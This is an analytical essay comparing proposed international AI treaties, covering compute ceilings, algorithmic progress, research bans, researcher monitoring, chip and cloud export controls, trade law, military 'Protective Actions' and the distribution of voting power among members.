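| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 20 | 2.7 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 500 | 5.7 |

If the trend has held, a developer in October 2026 could already train a model as capable as DeepSeek-V3 or GPT-4 without exceeding the ceiling. The ceiling would have become more than three times as permissive since August 2025, and no government has yet considered adopting it. Scher and colleagues expected some of this, writing that models trained at the threshold would be more capable, perhaps much more, by the time an agreement took effect.

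The threefold rate is a historical average. At a twofold rate, the hundredfold fall would take 6.6 years, and at a fivefold rate, 2.9. Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, reduced the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. That equals about two years of progress at the threefold rate. Steady progress would give the parties warning that their limits were failing, but a jump might not.

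### Who can move the thresholds

Miotti's treaty relies on lowering its compute ceiling as algorithms improve. The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the ceiling, and an international agency, which they would still have to negotiate, would later adjust it. Until that agency existed, the parties would have to review the ceiling but would have no stated voting rule for changing it. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the parties would have to lower the ceiling from 10²⁴ to 10²¹ FLOP in 6.3 years to keep up. The treaty's lighter regulation would initially start at 10²¹ FLOP.

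The MIRI draft has a faster procedure for changing thresholds. The CTB would propose changes based on its own tests of models trained in the monitored range, which show how much capability a given amount of compute now produces. It would also watch for new prompting methods that make an old model perform much better. If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it.

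Under the Conditional Treaty, AISIs would set and revise the threshold. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who think revisions may be needed as often as every couple of months. A yearly conference in Geneva would be far too slow for that, and a new invention like the transformer could make the conference's last decision obsolete within weeks. The Director-General's emergency power handles this case better than anything in the other two texts, although it puts a great deal of trust in one official.

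Lowering the thresholds works only until the limits reach home computers, which is why Scher and colleagues would also slow the algorithms themselves.

### Restricting research

AI capabilities grow through more compute and through better methods, so a limit on one leaves developers free to advance through the other. A research ban would be useful even if it only slowed progress. If it reduced the yearly improvement in methods from threefold to 30%, the hundredfold fall in the calculation above would take about 17.5 years. The parties would still have to lower the ceiling occasionally during a halt that might last decades, but they would have time to do so.

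Article VIII of the MIRI draft restricts research that would significantly improve the training of general-purpose AI or greatly reduce the compute it needs. It also restricts methods for training a model across scattered sites, where inspectors might miss it. The remaining restrictions cover better ways of making AI chips and faster or more efficient chip designs. Efficient chips are a problem because they use less electricity for the same work, which makes a secret data centre harder to find.

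A Research Controls division within the CTB would sort this work into two classes. Scientists could continue *controlled* research if their government monitored it and made it available to the division. They could not do *prohibited* research, and states would have to stop anyone from funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it. The ban is this broad so that it also covers work split between countries. If a company in one country employed a researcher in another who operated chips in a third, each of the three states would be responsible for its part.

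The draft permits and encourages research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks. It would restrict other approaches to AI, including brain-inspired systems, if they seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. Scher and colleagues fear that some of these approaches might need so few chips that the training limits would be useless.

Critics can reasonably object that the research ban is too broad. Scher and colleagues themselves say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and they hope the ban will do negligible damage outside AI, even if it is somewhat broad within the field. The line between general and specific research will often be unclear, because a team working on medical images could find a training method that works just as well for chatbots. For such cases, the draft requires each state to set up a secure system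 for reporting and containing accidental discoveries, so a hospital researcher might be unable to publish her best result.

Article VIII of the draft contains no exemption for research on alignment, meaning how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Yet one suggested condition for lifting the restrictions is an alignment field with a years-long record of solving its problems. Some alignment research changes how developers train general-purpose models, which the article restricts. The Research Controls division could classify this research as controlled and let it continue under supervision. Since the agreement is meant to give alignment researchers time, the drafters should have protected their work explicitly.

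A research ban would also face legal trouble, at least in the United States. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier draft, Scher (2025) called the idea "only a little crazy" and offered precedents. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, certain nuclear information is "born secret", meaning it is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. The government invoked the act in 1979 to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before a higher court could rule. American export rules restricted cryptography until 1996, and the main challenge to them, *Bernstein v. United States*, never reached the Supreme Court.

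Scher reasonably concludes that it is still unclear whether the US Constitution allows a ban on publishing AI research. This creates a risk for treaty partners, because the United States could promise such a ban and its courts could then block it.

Governments could start with milder measures. In 2014 the US government paused its funding for some *gain-of-function* research, which can make viruses more dangerous, without making the research illegal. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed on guidelines for recombinant DNA research that ruled out the most dangerous experiments. Scher and colleagues think restrictions on funding and publication would accomplish a lot, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. These precedents apply less well to AI, because companies pay for most AI research and can do it without publishing.

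### Watching the researchers

Each state would need an agency to identify its AI researchers, explain the rules to them and punish violations. Other parties would want their own evidence of compliance. The draft suggests that American and Chinese officials keep track of where researchers work and interview them, with the home state allowed to observe the interviews. The two countries could also place auditors inside risky organisations, including companies that used to develop frontier models.

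How intrusive this would be depends on how many people it covers. Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 contributors named in the publications on six leading models. Allowing for companies that publish no such lists, they estimated that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, roughly a million work for the most important hardware companies, and tens of millions may have some basic technical knowledge of AI. Interviewing 5,000 people is practical, but a secret project could recruit from the other groups.

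Some of those 5,000 would lose their jobs under the agreement, which would give them a reason to accept an illegal offer. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 after the Soviet Union collapsed, kept former Soviet weapons scientists employed in peaceful work. Scher and colleagues cite it as evidence that incentives can supplement penalties. Matching the salaries of top AI researchers would presumably cost much more per person.

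Scher called verification of the research ban one of the plan's weak points and described the list of methods as a kitchen-sink approach. A large project would probably attract attention because it needs many people and chips. A few researchers with ordinary computers might not, and they could test a new method on models just below 10²² FLOP without telling anyone. The CTB might not learn of the method until someone used it in a larger run.

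He added that watching people is enough only while people do most of the research. Once AI systems do most of it, interviews reveal little, and inspectors have to police how existing models are used, which is harder.

### Compute as a measure of danger

Both standing bans depend on training compute, and some researchers doubt that it tracks danger well enough. Scholefield and colleagues cite Sara Hooker, who argues that the link between compute and capability is an observed pattern, not a law of nature. A limit on training also does not restrict computation done while a model is in use, which OpenAI's o-series models, for example, rely on to improve their answers. Scher and colleagues accept that this may be an early sign of a shift away from the kind of AI their agreement can control.

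The alternatives to limiting compute also have problems. Scholefield and colleagues report that a model's design is hard to express as a number, and that there is no standard measure of training data quality. The number of parameters tends to rise with compute but is harder to monitor. PauseAI, a campaign group, would also cover models likely to exceed GPT-4's capabilities, but it admits that capabilities are hard to predict.

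Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as an initial filter. This defence works for the Conditional Treaty, where crossing the threshold leads to an audit. It works less well for a ban, which prohibits even harmless models above the threshold unless they qualify for an exception. MIRI's case for a ban therefore has to rest on the belief that missing one dangerous model could kill everyone, and that this risk justifies banning any number of harmless ones. A government that finds this belief exaggerated has little reason to accept a ceiling as low as 10²⁴ FLOP.

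### The conditional pause

Under the Conditional Treaty, a pause would depend on the risk from the model itself. That risk may come from loss of human control, another malfunction or deliberate misuse. To decide whether it is unacceptable, AISIs would use the results of tests by public bodies during development and any safety case they had requested. Testers in this field typically check whether a model can do things such as hack, deceive, plan over long periods and spread copies of itself. The Conditional Treaty does not list a failed security or governance audit as grounds for a pause, so a developer with a harmless model and very poor security could apparently continue.

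Two proposals suggest stricter ways of deciding which models may be developed. In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil would have developers provide affirmative evidence of safety, ideally by showing that they understand how a system reaches its conclusions. They concede that no developer can do this at present and suggest broader risk assessments instead. Duncan Cass-Beggs and others propose a framework convention with two levels of risk. Only an international laboratory could develop a model above the "tolerable" level, and nobody could develop one above the "unacceptable" level until adequate safety and control mechanisms became available.

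That last clause at least gives a condition for ending the prohibition. The Conditional Treaty gives none, although the AISIs that made the finding could presumably withdraw it after the developer fixed the problem. In the MIRI draft, the CTB lifts its own pause orders. Miotti's ceiling may be lifted once the future agency has "compelling evidence" that it can build and deploy superintelligence safely. The same agency would research highly powerful systems, so it would be judging its own work. If it had to build such systems to study them, it would also run the risk the treaty was meant to prevent.

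The Conditional Treaty's pause is also narrow. It applies only to the model that the AISIs examined, so a competitor could continue developing a similar model until its own tests went badly. The CTB's power to halt a whole class of training runs would prevent this. Because the treaty pauses only development, a company could apparently keep using the unfinished model internally, where an AI that is good at AI research may do the most harm.

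Scher and colleagues would say that any such pause may come too late. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control who runs it as well as who trains it, which requires much more invasive monitoring. Scher compared AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog, where the driver knows the edge is getting closer but cannot see it, and so should brake early. Fast training adds to the problem, since a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 12 days on 100,000 H100s. An institute that tested the model once a month would arrive after the training had finished.

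The AISIs' power to approve testing intervals partly answers this objection. They could, for instance, require a test after every tenth of the planned compute and forbid the developer to continue until the results were in. This would help with capabilities that grow gradually and that testers know how to look for, but not with dangers that the tests miss.

The better argument for the Conditional Treaty is that governments might adopt it years earlier than a ban, because it lets development continue until someone finds a problem and so requires them to give up much less at the start. Scholefield and colleagues expect that the public and governments may act only after AI has caused concrete harm, and they want companies to report incidents so that evidence builds up. Scher concedes that a ban could also arrive too late, after chips had spread more widely and AI systems had taken over much of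 the research.

Governments could also combine the two approaches. The MIRI draft already does so below its ceiling, where the CTB can approve a run and pause it later. The Conditional Treaty could add a second, much higher threshold, above which a developer would have to stop unless the AISIs were convinced that the model was safe. Most developers would keep the freedom that the treaty now gives them, but the largest runs could no longer continue on inconclusive tests.

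## Duties toward states that stay outside

A state that limits its own AI developers gains little if the work moves to a country without limits. Most of the proposals therefore specify how members should treat non-parties. These rules are meant to stop non-parties from building what members have given up, and to make joining more attractive than staying out.

Scher and colleagues care mostly about prevention. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together but let everyone else continue, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Both delays are too short to help much with a plan that may need decades. Belfield is also concerned about unfair competition. A country without AI rules could become a "compute haven", like a tax haven, and draw business away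 from countries that regulate.

Most members would have fairly light duties under the MIRI draft. A party must not supply chips to outsiders unless the Coalition Technical Body (CTB) authorises it. It must also assist, or at least not impede, other parties' reasonable efforts to prevent superintelligence abroad. The draft encourages parties to look for dangerous projects in non-party states but does not oblige them to. A small member could therefore comply by withholding chips from outsiders and not impeding a larger member's prevention efforts.

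The table lists the possible measures from mildest to most severe.

| Measure | Who decides | Evidence needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import ban (Trager and colleagues) | Each member, under its own trade law | Where the AI in a product's supply chain came from | Most products don't show which AI helped make them |
| Chip denial (Scher and colleagues, Belfield, O'Keefe) | The CTB, or the exporting states | Only that the buyer's state is a non-party or lacks a certificate | Smuggling and Chinese chips |
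| Denial of cloud or model access (an option in the MIRI draft) | Not specified | Who the customer is | Intermediaries and copied model weights |
| Sabotage and force (MIRI draft) | Any party, with review by the Executive Council | "Credible evidence" of work on superintelligence | Mistakes, and targets that can strike back |

### Import bans

Under the proposal by Trager and colleagues, members would allow the sale of AI products only if every jurisdiction in the supply chain had a certificate from the International AI Organization (IAIO). Each member, rather than the IAIO, would enforce this rule through its own law. In a stricter version, members would have to pass such a law to keep their own certificates. A shorter summary by Trager and colleagues makes the import ban one of the standards for certification and mentions a ban on chip exports as a possible second.

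The stricter version addresses a common weakness of sanctions. A government that punishes another country loses trade, while every other government shares the benefit, so each would rather leave sanctions to others. If certification requires the ban, a government that stops enforcing it risks losing its own access to members' markets. Members could therefore avoid enforcement only by acting together. This might not hold for the largest economies. If the United States dropped the ban, the other members would have to choose between overlooking the violation and cutting themselves off from the American market.

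Customs officers would also need to know which AI systems had contributed to a product. This seems feasible for a chatbot or a robot, because the seller knows which model it runs on. But if an AI system helped to design a gearbox, inspecting the gearbox would not reveal it. Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical goods. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists identifying the components and actors in AI supply chains as an unsolved problem. In its example, a model produces something resembling copyrighted material, and a court might have to determine whether the fault lies in the training data, the model's design or the user's prompt. The customs problem seems harder, because the court would at least have the output and a suspect model to examine.

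Published model weights make tracing even harder. A company in a certified country could download a model from an uncertified country and use it to design goods for export. The ban's literal wording would cover those goods, so members would have to investigate one another's exporters or accept that the ban affects only companies that openly sell AI from uncertified countries.

The best precedent for trade measures is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Parties had to stop importing these chemicals from non-parties and, later, stop exporting the chemicals to them. They also banned imports of some products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A non-party could keep trading if the parties found that it was following the rules anyway. An IAIO certificate would work in much the same way. By 2009, every member of the United Nations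 had ratified the protocol. The trade measures were one reason, but richer countries also helped poorer ones pay for the change, and chemical companies had substitutes to sell.

The protocol also required its parties to consider banning goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with a banned solvent. In 1993 they decided that this was not feasible. A gearbox designed by AI is likewise made with AI but does not contain it. An import ban therefore looks workable if it is limited to AI models, AI services and machines that run on them, but not if it covers everything AI helped to make.

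Trager and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which found that treaties with a trade component are much more likely to achieve their aims. But the successful treaties in that study were mainly about trade and finance, so adding a trade penalty to a safety treaty might not make it work equally well.

### The bans under trade law

Trager and colleagues argue that their bans would, at first sight, comply with World Trade Organization (WTO) rules. They assume that these rules apply to AI, though they call this debatable. The main treaty on goods, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), generally forbids import bans and requires members to treat similar goods from different member countries alike. But Article XX(b) lets a country take measures necessary to protect human life or health, as long as they don't discriminate arbitrarily or serve as disguised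 protectionism. The WTO's agreement on services has a similar exception. Its agreement on technical barriers to trade favours product rules based on international standards, which the IAIO could supply.

A ban might still have to pass a necessity test. WTO judges would weigh the importance of the goal, how much the ban helps achieve it and how much it restricts trade. They would also ask whether a less restrictive alternative was reasonably available. If customs officers can't identify the forbidden goods, the ban contributes little to safety, so it may fail the test.

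In the 1990s, the United States banned shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles. The WTO's Appellate Body accepted the aim but ruled in 1998 that the United States had applied the ban unfairly, partly because it shut out even shrimp caught with turtle-safe nets if they came from uncertified countries. The United States made its rules more flexible and tried to negotiate with the countries affected, and the Appellate Body accepted the revised policy in 2001.

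The IAIO would also certify countries rather than individual companies, so a careful AI developer in a badly regulated country could make the same complaint as the shrimp exporters. Members could address this complaint by letting individual companies prove that they follow the standards. But someone would then have to inspect those companies, and Trager and colleagues designed the IAIO to avoid such inspections.

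They also rely on Article XXI of the GATT, which allows a country to take action it considers necessary for its essential security. The clause they cite applies "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". In 2019 a WTO panel held that judges could review whether such an emergency existed, and in 2022 other panels rejected the American claim that national security justified tariffs on steel. A general fear of future AI might not qualify as an emergency either. The GATT also protects action that a state takes under the UN Charter to maintain peace, so a ban ordered by the Security Council would be much easier to defend.

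Trade law would probably not stop a determined coalition from restricting trade with outside states, even if the coalition's legal case was weak. The WTO's Appellate Body has had too few judges to hear appeals since 2019, so a country that loses a dispute can appeal and leave it unresolved. No country has brought a WTO case against the Montreal Protocol's trade measures. The legal risk would be greatest for a small group that acted without broad support or an agreed international standard.

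### Denying chips and chip-making equipment

Besides banning imports, which reduces what an outsider can earn from AI, a treaty can limit what the outsider can build by banning exports to it. Under Article VI of the MIRI draft, the CTB would by default refuse any sale of AI chips, or of the equipment to make them, to a non-party, even without evidence that the buyer intends anything dangerous.

The article also covers ordinary computer chips. Parties may sell outsiders advanced chips, or the equipment to make them, only if the CTB authorises and tracks the sale. The draft counts every chip made with 28-nanometre or newer technology as advanced, which includes chips in many phones, cars and televisions. The article does not specify whether finished goods count, so a literal reading could make the CTB responsible for much of a non-party's electronics trade. Belfield would restrict far less.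 He and his co-authors estimated that state-of-the-art AI chips were less than 1% of high-end chips and about 1 in 400,000 of all chips.

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would stop its members from exporting large quantities of the chips it covers to any state that the International AI Agency had not found compliant. This rule borrows from Article III of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which makes exports of nuclear material conditional on IAEA safeguards. A state that was refused chips could improve its regulation and ask for another assessment. The agreement would need active help from only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, where the key suppliers are. Belfield expects the other four to join the United States because they share its concerns about China, value their ties with Washington and would not want unsafe AI developed elsewhere.

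In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe proposes that members commit to denying exports to states outside the agreement, adopting domestic safety rules, and sharing the benefits of AI. He estimates that the United States and its allies contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. Their cooperation might at first resemble CoCom, the committee through which Western countries coordinated exports to the communist bloc during the Cold War. He would add procedures to restrain the most powerful members from acting alone. A member that broke the safety rules could be expelled and lose access to both chips and frontier models.

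Chips are a good incentive because they quickly go out of date. Belfield argues that a state cannot stockpile them for long, so it must keep qualifying for new ones. But the benefits of joining differ greatly between the designs. Under Belfield's agreement, a certified state could use its chips to train frontier models. Under the MIRI draft, a party would receive chips but would have to accept inspectors and could not use the chips for large training runs. A non-party could still rent monitored chips in a member state, so a country that only wants AI services for its hospitals could stay out and lose little. The draft offers more to a country that wants its own data centres or a chip industry.

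Whether China joins makes a bigger difference. Existing export control groups often have a "no undercut" policy, under which members do not sell what another member has refused to supply. In the MIRI draft, China is a founder, so Chinese and Western manufacturers would refuse the same customers. Belfield's agency would probably not include China, so a country that failed certification could turn to Chinese suppliers. In 2024 he judged that China was years if not decades away from a self-sufficient chip industry. O'Keefe left open whether China's efforts would succeed. The longer a coalition without China denied chips to other countries, the more potential customers a Chinese manufacturer would have.

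Belfield concedes that his agreement could look unfair in the same way as the NPT, which lets some states keep a dangerous technology and denies it to the rest. He expects resentment from large chip importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. He answers that the United States already restricts chips worldwide, and that his agreement would at least give excluded states a way to regain access. This defence is reasonable as long as countries that pass the regulatory test get chips regardless of their politics.

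### What supplier controls have achieved

The main nuclear exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Scher and colleagues accept the common view that the wider non-proliferation system kept the number of nuclear states lower than it might have been. But the controls did not stop Pakistan from building nuclear weapons, using parts bought from foreign companies and centrifuge designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands. Khan's network later sold nuclear technology to other countries.

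In 2008, the suppliers also exempted India from their rule that a customer must open all its nuclear facilities to inspection, after the United States urged them to. India had stayed outside the NPT for decades, but it got much of what membership was supposed to offer because it had become important enough. Governments deciding whether to join an AI agreement would notice such exceptions.

Controls on AI chips are newer. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In 2024, Belfield called the controls mostly successful and thought smuggling was relatively small. In May 2025, the Carnegie Endowment warned that looser rules for third countries would allow large-scale smuggling to continue. MIRI's estimate of 100,000 to 1 million smuggled H100s also suggests that Belfield was too optimistic.

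Ansari explains why smuggling is hard to stop. The controls rely on someone to check who uses a chip after its sale, notice when it passes through a third country, and prevent a banned customer from renting equivalent computing power or combining many weaker chips, but they provide no means of doing so. A treaty that required every member to register its chips would help, but only until a chip reached a country outside the register.

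The controls' effect on China's AI industry is hard to measure because nobody knows how fast the industry would have grown without them. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading Chinese company was only about six months behind the United States in 2025, three years after the controls began. Controls on that scale may slow a large country, but states can't rely on them to keep it from reaching the frontier of AI.

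American policy has also changed often. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into tiers with different access to chips, and the Trump administration dropped it that May. The Carnegie Endowment recommended keeping some kind of tier system, with better treatment for partners such as India, Israel and Poland, and using chips to win over countries not firmly aligned with either side. It warned that excessive controls would shut American companies out of major markets. In August 2025, the administration agreed to let NVIDIA sell a weakened chip to China in return for 15% of the revenue. In December, President Trump said NVIDIA could also sell its stronger H200 there for a 25% share.

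In June 2026, the Commerce Department applied the same body of law to AI models in a short-lived order against Anthropic. Within four years, Washington has used export controls to slow a rival, raise money and manage the release of a product. This record is a poor basis for Belfield's agreement, because a government has little reason to adopt burdensome AI rules in exchange for access to chips if it expects a less careful country to buy the same access or the next administration to change the terms.

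### Denying cloud and model access

A non-party without chips can rent them abroad or pay to use someone else's model. The MIRI draft allows both, although the rented chips would remain under CTB monitoring. Scher and colleagues say members could ban either kind of access if necessary, but they don't specify who would decide or what would justify a ban. O'Keefe would consider extending export controls to large amounts of cloud computing and to the weights of high-risk models.

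Cloud providers would have to know who was actually using their services, because a banned developer could rent computing power through a company in a member state or divide its work among several accounts. The United States has proposed regulating cloud services that give restricted customers the equivalent of banned chips, but such rules depend on providers noticing these arrangements.

A ban on model access can be clumsy. According to Andrea Miotti, writing in the magazine Persuasion in 2026, the order against Anthropic barred foreign nationals and so forced the company to disable both models. A treaty could exclude customers by country instead of by nationality, which would be easier to apply. Such an exclusion would still not affect anyone who already had a copy of the weights, whether published or stolen.

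Leaving access open also helps prevent secret projects. A country that can rent the chips it needs has less reason to build its own data centres, and inspectors can watch the rented chips. Members can also end the rental if the customer misbehaves, whereas they cannot easily take back exported chips. Renting makes membership less valuable, but that seems acceptable for a treaty whose main aim is to prevent secret projects, and the drafters were probably right to make this ban optional.

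### Protective Actions

If denial fails, Article XII of the MIRI draft permits what it calls *Protective Actions*, which include cyberattacks to sabotage AI development, seizure of chip clusters and military strikes on AI hardware. These actions may target parties as well as non-parties. Except in an emergency, milder steps come first, such as economic sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

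Any party may decide to act, but only if it has credible evidence that the target is working on superintelligence in violation of the agreement's limits, or is about to. Its response must be necessary and proportionate, and it must publish a statement of the attack's purpose, its targets and the conditions that would end it. It may not take territory, change the target's government or seize resources. The Executive Council reviews each action and can penalise misuse, but because it decides by consensus, either the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

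The standard of evidence is lower than it sounds because the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits wants superintelligence. A company in a non-party state could repeat DeepSeek-V3's training run, which was three times the limit, on 1,000 H100s in about 35 days. Even if the company only wanted to sell a chatbot, another country could treat the run as grounds for an attack. The attacking country would judge for itself what was necessary and proportionate.

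There may also be too little time to check the evidence. When one party questions another's conduct, the questioned party has 36 hours to acknowledge the question and five days to explain itself. A large data centre could finish a prohibited training run well before the five days are up, and the developer could then copy the model to another site. Destroying the data centre would prevent the next run but would not remove the finished model.

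Scher and colleagues cite several cases of states using such measures. The computer worm Stuxnet, reportedly an American and Israeli project, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010. Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Iraq's refusal to cooperate with weapons inspectors led to a bombing campaign in 1998. Scher and colleagues say that precedents show only that a measure is possible, and the record supports their caution. Fifteen years after Stuxnet, Israel and the United States still saw reason to bomb Iran's nuclear programme, and UN sanctions did not make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons.

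None of the targets in these military cases had nuclear weapons. A strike on a data centre in Russia, India or Pakistan could start a nuclear war. Scher and colleagues might accept that risk, given how dangerous they think superintelligence is. A government less certain of the danger probably would not, and a nuclear-armed non-party could count on that. The threat of force would therefore deter mainly weaker states, which are also the easiest to stop by withholding chips.

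### Force and the UN Charter

The MIRI draft bases Protective Actions on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments and lawyers accept that a state may also act against an attack that is about to happen. The traditional test requires a danger so immediate that the state has no other option and no time to deliberate. Training an AI model is not an armed attack, and whether it will lead to a catastrophe is a disputed prediction. Scher and colleagues argue that superintelligence could emerge too fast for a state to wait, which may be a good reason to change the law but does not show that the law already permits a strike.

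The closest legal precedent also goes against them. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, it claimed self-defence against a future nuclear attack. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the strike. Governments have sometimes reacted more mildly to later strikes, but a lack of condemnation does not create a legal right to strike.

The agreement could not create that right on its own. Its parties would promise not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression or retaliate against it, but a state that never joined would not have promised this. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, a state's duties under the Charter also override its duties under other treaties. The Security Council can authorise force against a threat to peace, even when no attack has occurred. The United States and China could together propose a resolution authorising force,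 but Russia, France and Britain could each veto it.

Scher and colleagues give two reasons for stating in the treaty that force may be used, which similar treaties leave implicit. They think an open threat deters better and written limits make abuse less likely. The second reason is sound, since governments that fear a dangerous AI project may attack it whatever the treaty says. But the draft lets a single party declare its own attack lawful, which could make an attack easier to justify at home. The drafters could keep the limits and the public statement but require the Executive Council's consent except in a real emergency. In an article in Persuasion, Miotti suggests milder measures against countries that try to develop superintelligence, namely export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation. He does not mention military action.

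## Equal or unequal duties among members

A treaty can be unequal because it sets different rules for different members, because the same rules burden some members far more than others, or because a few governments make every decision. These inequalities need different remedies. The NPT has one set of rules for five nuclear powers and another for everyone else. The MIRI draft has nearly identical rules for all members but gives only two of them a vote.

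### The same limits at different costs

The training limits in MIRI's proposed agreement would apply to the United States and China as much as to any other member. *The Coalition* (2025), MIRI's essay defending the agreement, presents this as the main difference from non-proliferation, which tries to keep dangerous technology from spreading beyond those who already have it. The essay compares the agreement to wartime alliances between rivals, such as that between the Western Allies and the Soviet Union. Each ally had its own reason to make sacrifices because the enemy threatened all of them.

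The United States and China would give up the most in one respect, since they host most frontier developers. Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement would end the American lead in AI. But a uniform ceiling also favours countries whose companies trained large models before the agreement. Those companies could keep running models trained above 10²⁴ FLOP, while a country that started late could not train an equivalent until better algorithms brought one under the ceiling. Until then, an Indonesian company would have to rent an American or Chinese model or download one with published weights.

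Other uniform rules also favour large countries, though less obviously. Every member has the same cap of 20 challenge inspections a year. Twenty inspections might cover every data centre in a small country, but only a small fraction of those in the United States. The rules on moving chips have a similar effect, because they apply mainly to small clusters. A country whose only AI chips belong to a few universities might have to move all of them.

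The budget favours the smaller members because only countries on the Executive Council pay for it. At first, those would be the United States and China. The earlier version of the text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from If Anyone Builds It, would have all parties contribute on a scale derived from the UN's. The United States and China together owe about 42% of the UN's regular budget, so the later version would spare the other members more than half of the bill. They would still pay for their own regulators.

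### Two governments with a veto

The Executive Council sets policy, adopts the budget and appoints the head of the Coalition Technical Body (CTB). It acts only by consensus, and each member can veto the CTB's decisions. American and Chinese inspectors must approve every monitored training run, wherever it takes place. The CTB must give both governments all the information it collects, but has no such duty to anyone else. The Council may invite other parties to its debates, where they can speak but not vote.

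The Council can also amend the agreement. It must send a proposed amendment to all parties with an explanation, but the amendment takes effect as soon as the Council's own members agree. Other parties can suggest amendments, which the Council can reject, and can attend a review conference every three years. The article requires the support of only two parties for an amendment, although Scher and colleagues say in their commentary that revisions "require substantial support from the parties". A party that objected could leave, but would then lose its large chip clusters.

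Even the NPT protects its members better than Scher and colleagues' proposal does. An NPT amendment needs the support of a majority of the parties, including the five recognised nuclear powers and every party on the IAEA's board, and then binds only the states that ratify it. Scher and colleagues say they modelled their Council on that board, but the board has 35 members and none of them has a veto.

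Scher and colleagues give several reasons for concentrating power this way. No agreement can work without the United States and China, which would have the most influence under any voting rule. A small Council can also change the rules quickly as AI develops. Each country will want to verify the other's compliance for itself, and because both must consent to a change, neither can weaken the limits alone under short-term pressure. Scher and colleagues expect the Council to expand to other states with significant power or leverage over AI, and leave its membership to negotiation. If new members also received vetoes, each addition would make the Council slower.

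The vetoes that protect the United States and China from each other give the other members no protection when the two act together. The two governments could agree to raise the training ceiling, exempt a joint project or declare that superintelligence had become safe to build. If MIRI is right about the danger, wrongly declaring it safe could kill people everywhere, so the other members have as much at stake in that decision as the United States and China do.

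The earlier draft gave them far more say. All parties would meet at least once a year, with one vote each, to set overall policy and adopt the budget. They would also elect ten of the Council's 15 members. The other five seats would go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, who would have no veto. If all 15 members voted, eight could order an inspection in the United States over American objections. Developers would also have some protection against delay, because a training run would count as approved if the agency did not respond within 30 days or give notice that it needed longer.

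The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, would be less likely to join because that Council could investigate them. The Montreal Protocol offers a compromise. Its parties can adjust their limits by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both the developing and the industrialised countries, and the result binds all parties. An AI agreement could let the Council tighten limits alone but require a majority of all parties to loosen them. The United States and China would keep their vetoes and could still act quickly in an emergency, and would lose only the power to release themselves from the ban.

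### Taiwan's chip factories

Scher and colleagues suggest an arrangement for Taiwan modelled on the one it has with the IAEA. Taiwan would declare itself bound by the agreement's principles and open its sites to routine and challenge inspections, but it would have no formal part in any decision.

Nuclear inspections in Taiwan are an imperfect precedent for AI inspections there. The nuclear inspectors work for the IAEA, which has about 180 member states. The AI inspectors would work with a body that answers to the United States and China, and China claims Taiwan as its own territory. The CTB would have to tell Beijing everything it learned in Taiwanese factories, including information that could be very useful to Chinese chipmakers.

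The draft's trade rules would also cause problems for Taiwan. Only parties may operate factories that could supply a superintelligence project, so Taiwan would need an explicit exception to keep its main industry. Even if Taiwan had all the rights of a party, its chipmaker TSMC could not receive new equipment for making AI chips without the Council's consensus. China could therefore stop TSMC from replacing its machines. Scher and colleagues chose this rule because a country might join, build up a chip industry and then leave. That worry is reasonable for most countries but less relevant to Taiwan, which already makes most of the world's AI chips. The agreement could instead guarantee Taiwan enough replacement equipment to maintain its existing capacity.

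The agreement would also have to say that it does not settle Taiwan's status. Each party must enforce the ban within its own borders, and without this statement China could present that duty as recognition of its authority over the island.

The Netherlands would have a milder version of the same problem. It would be a full member, but the Dutch company ASML would need American and Chinese consent to sell a lithography machine for AI chips, even to another member.

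### Standards and tiers in the other designs

Trager and colleagues propose a single standard for every jurisdiction that wants a certificate. The law of a country with no frontier developers would have to meet the same test as American law. Certified jurisdictions would not all benefit equally, though, since a certificate would not guarantee access to chips.

Some governments would also have much more work to do than others. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that the 20 jurisdictions regulate similar subjects in similar terms but differ in almost everything else. Only the European Union and South Korea use a numerical trigger to decide which general-purpose models their rules cover. If the international standard included a compute threshold, as in Trager and colleagues' example, the other 18 would have to add one.

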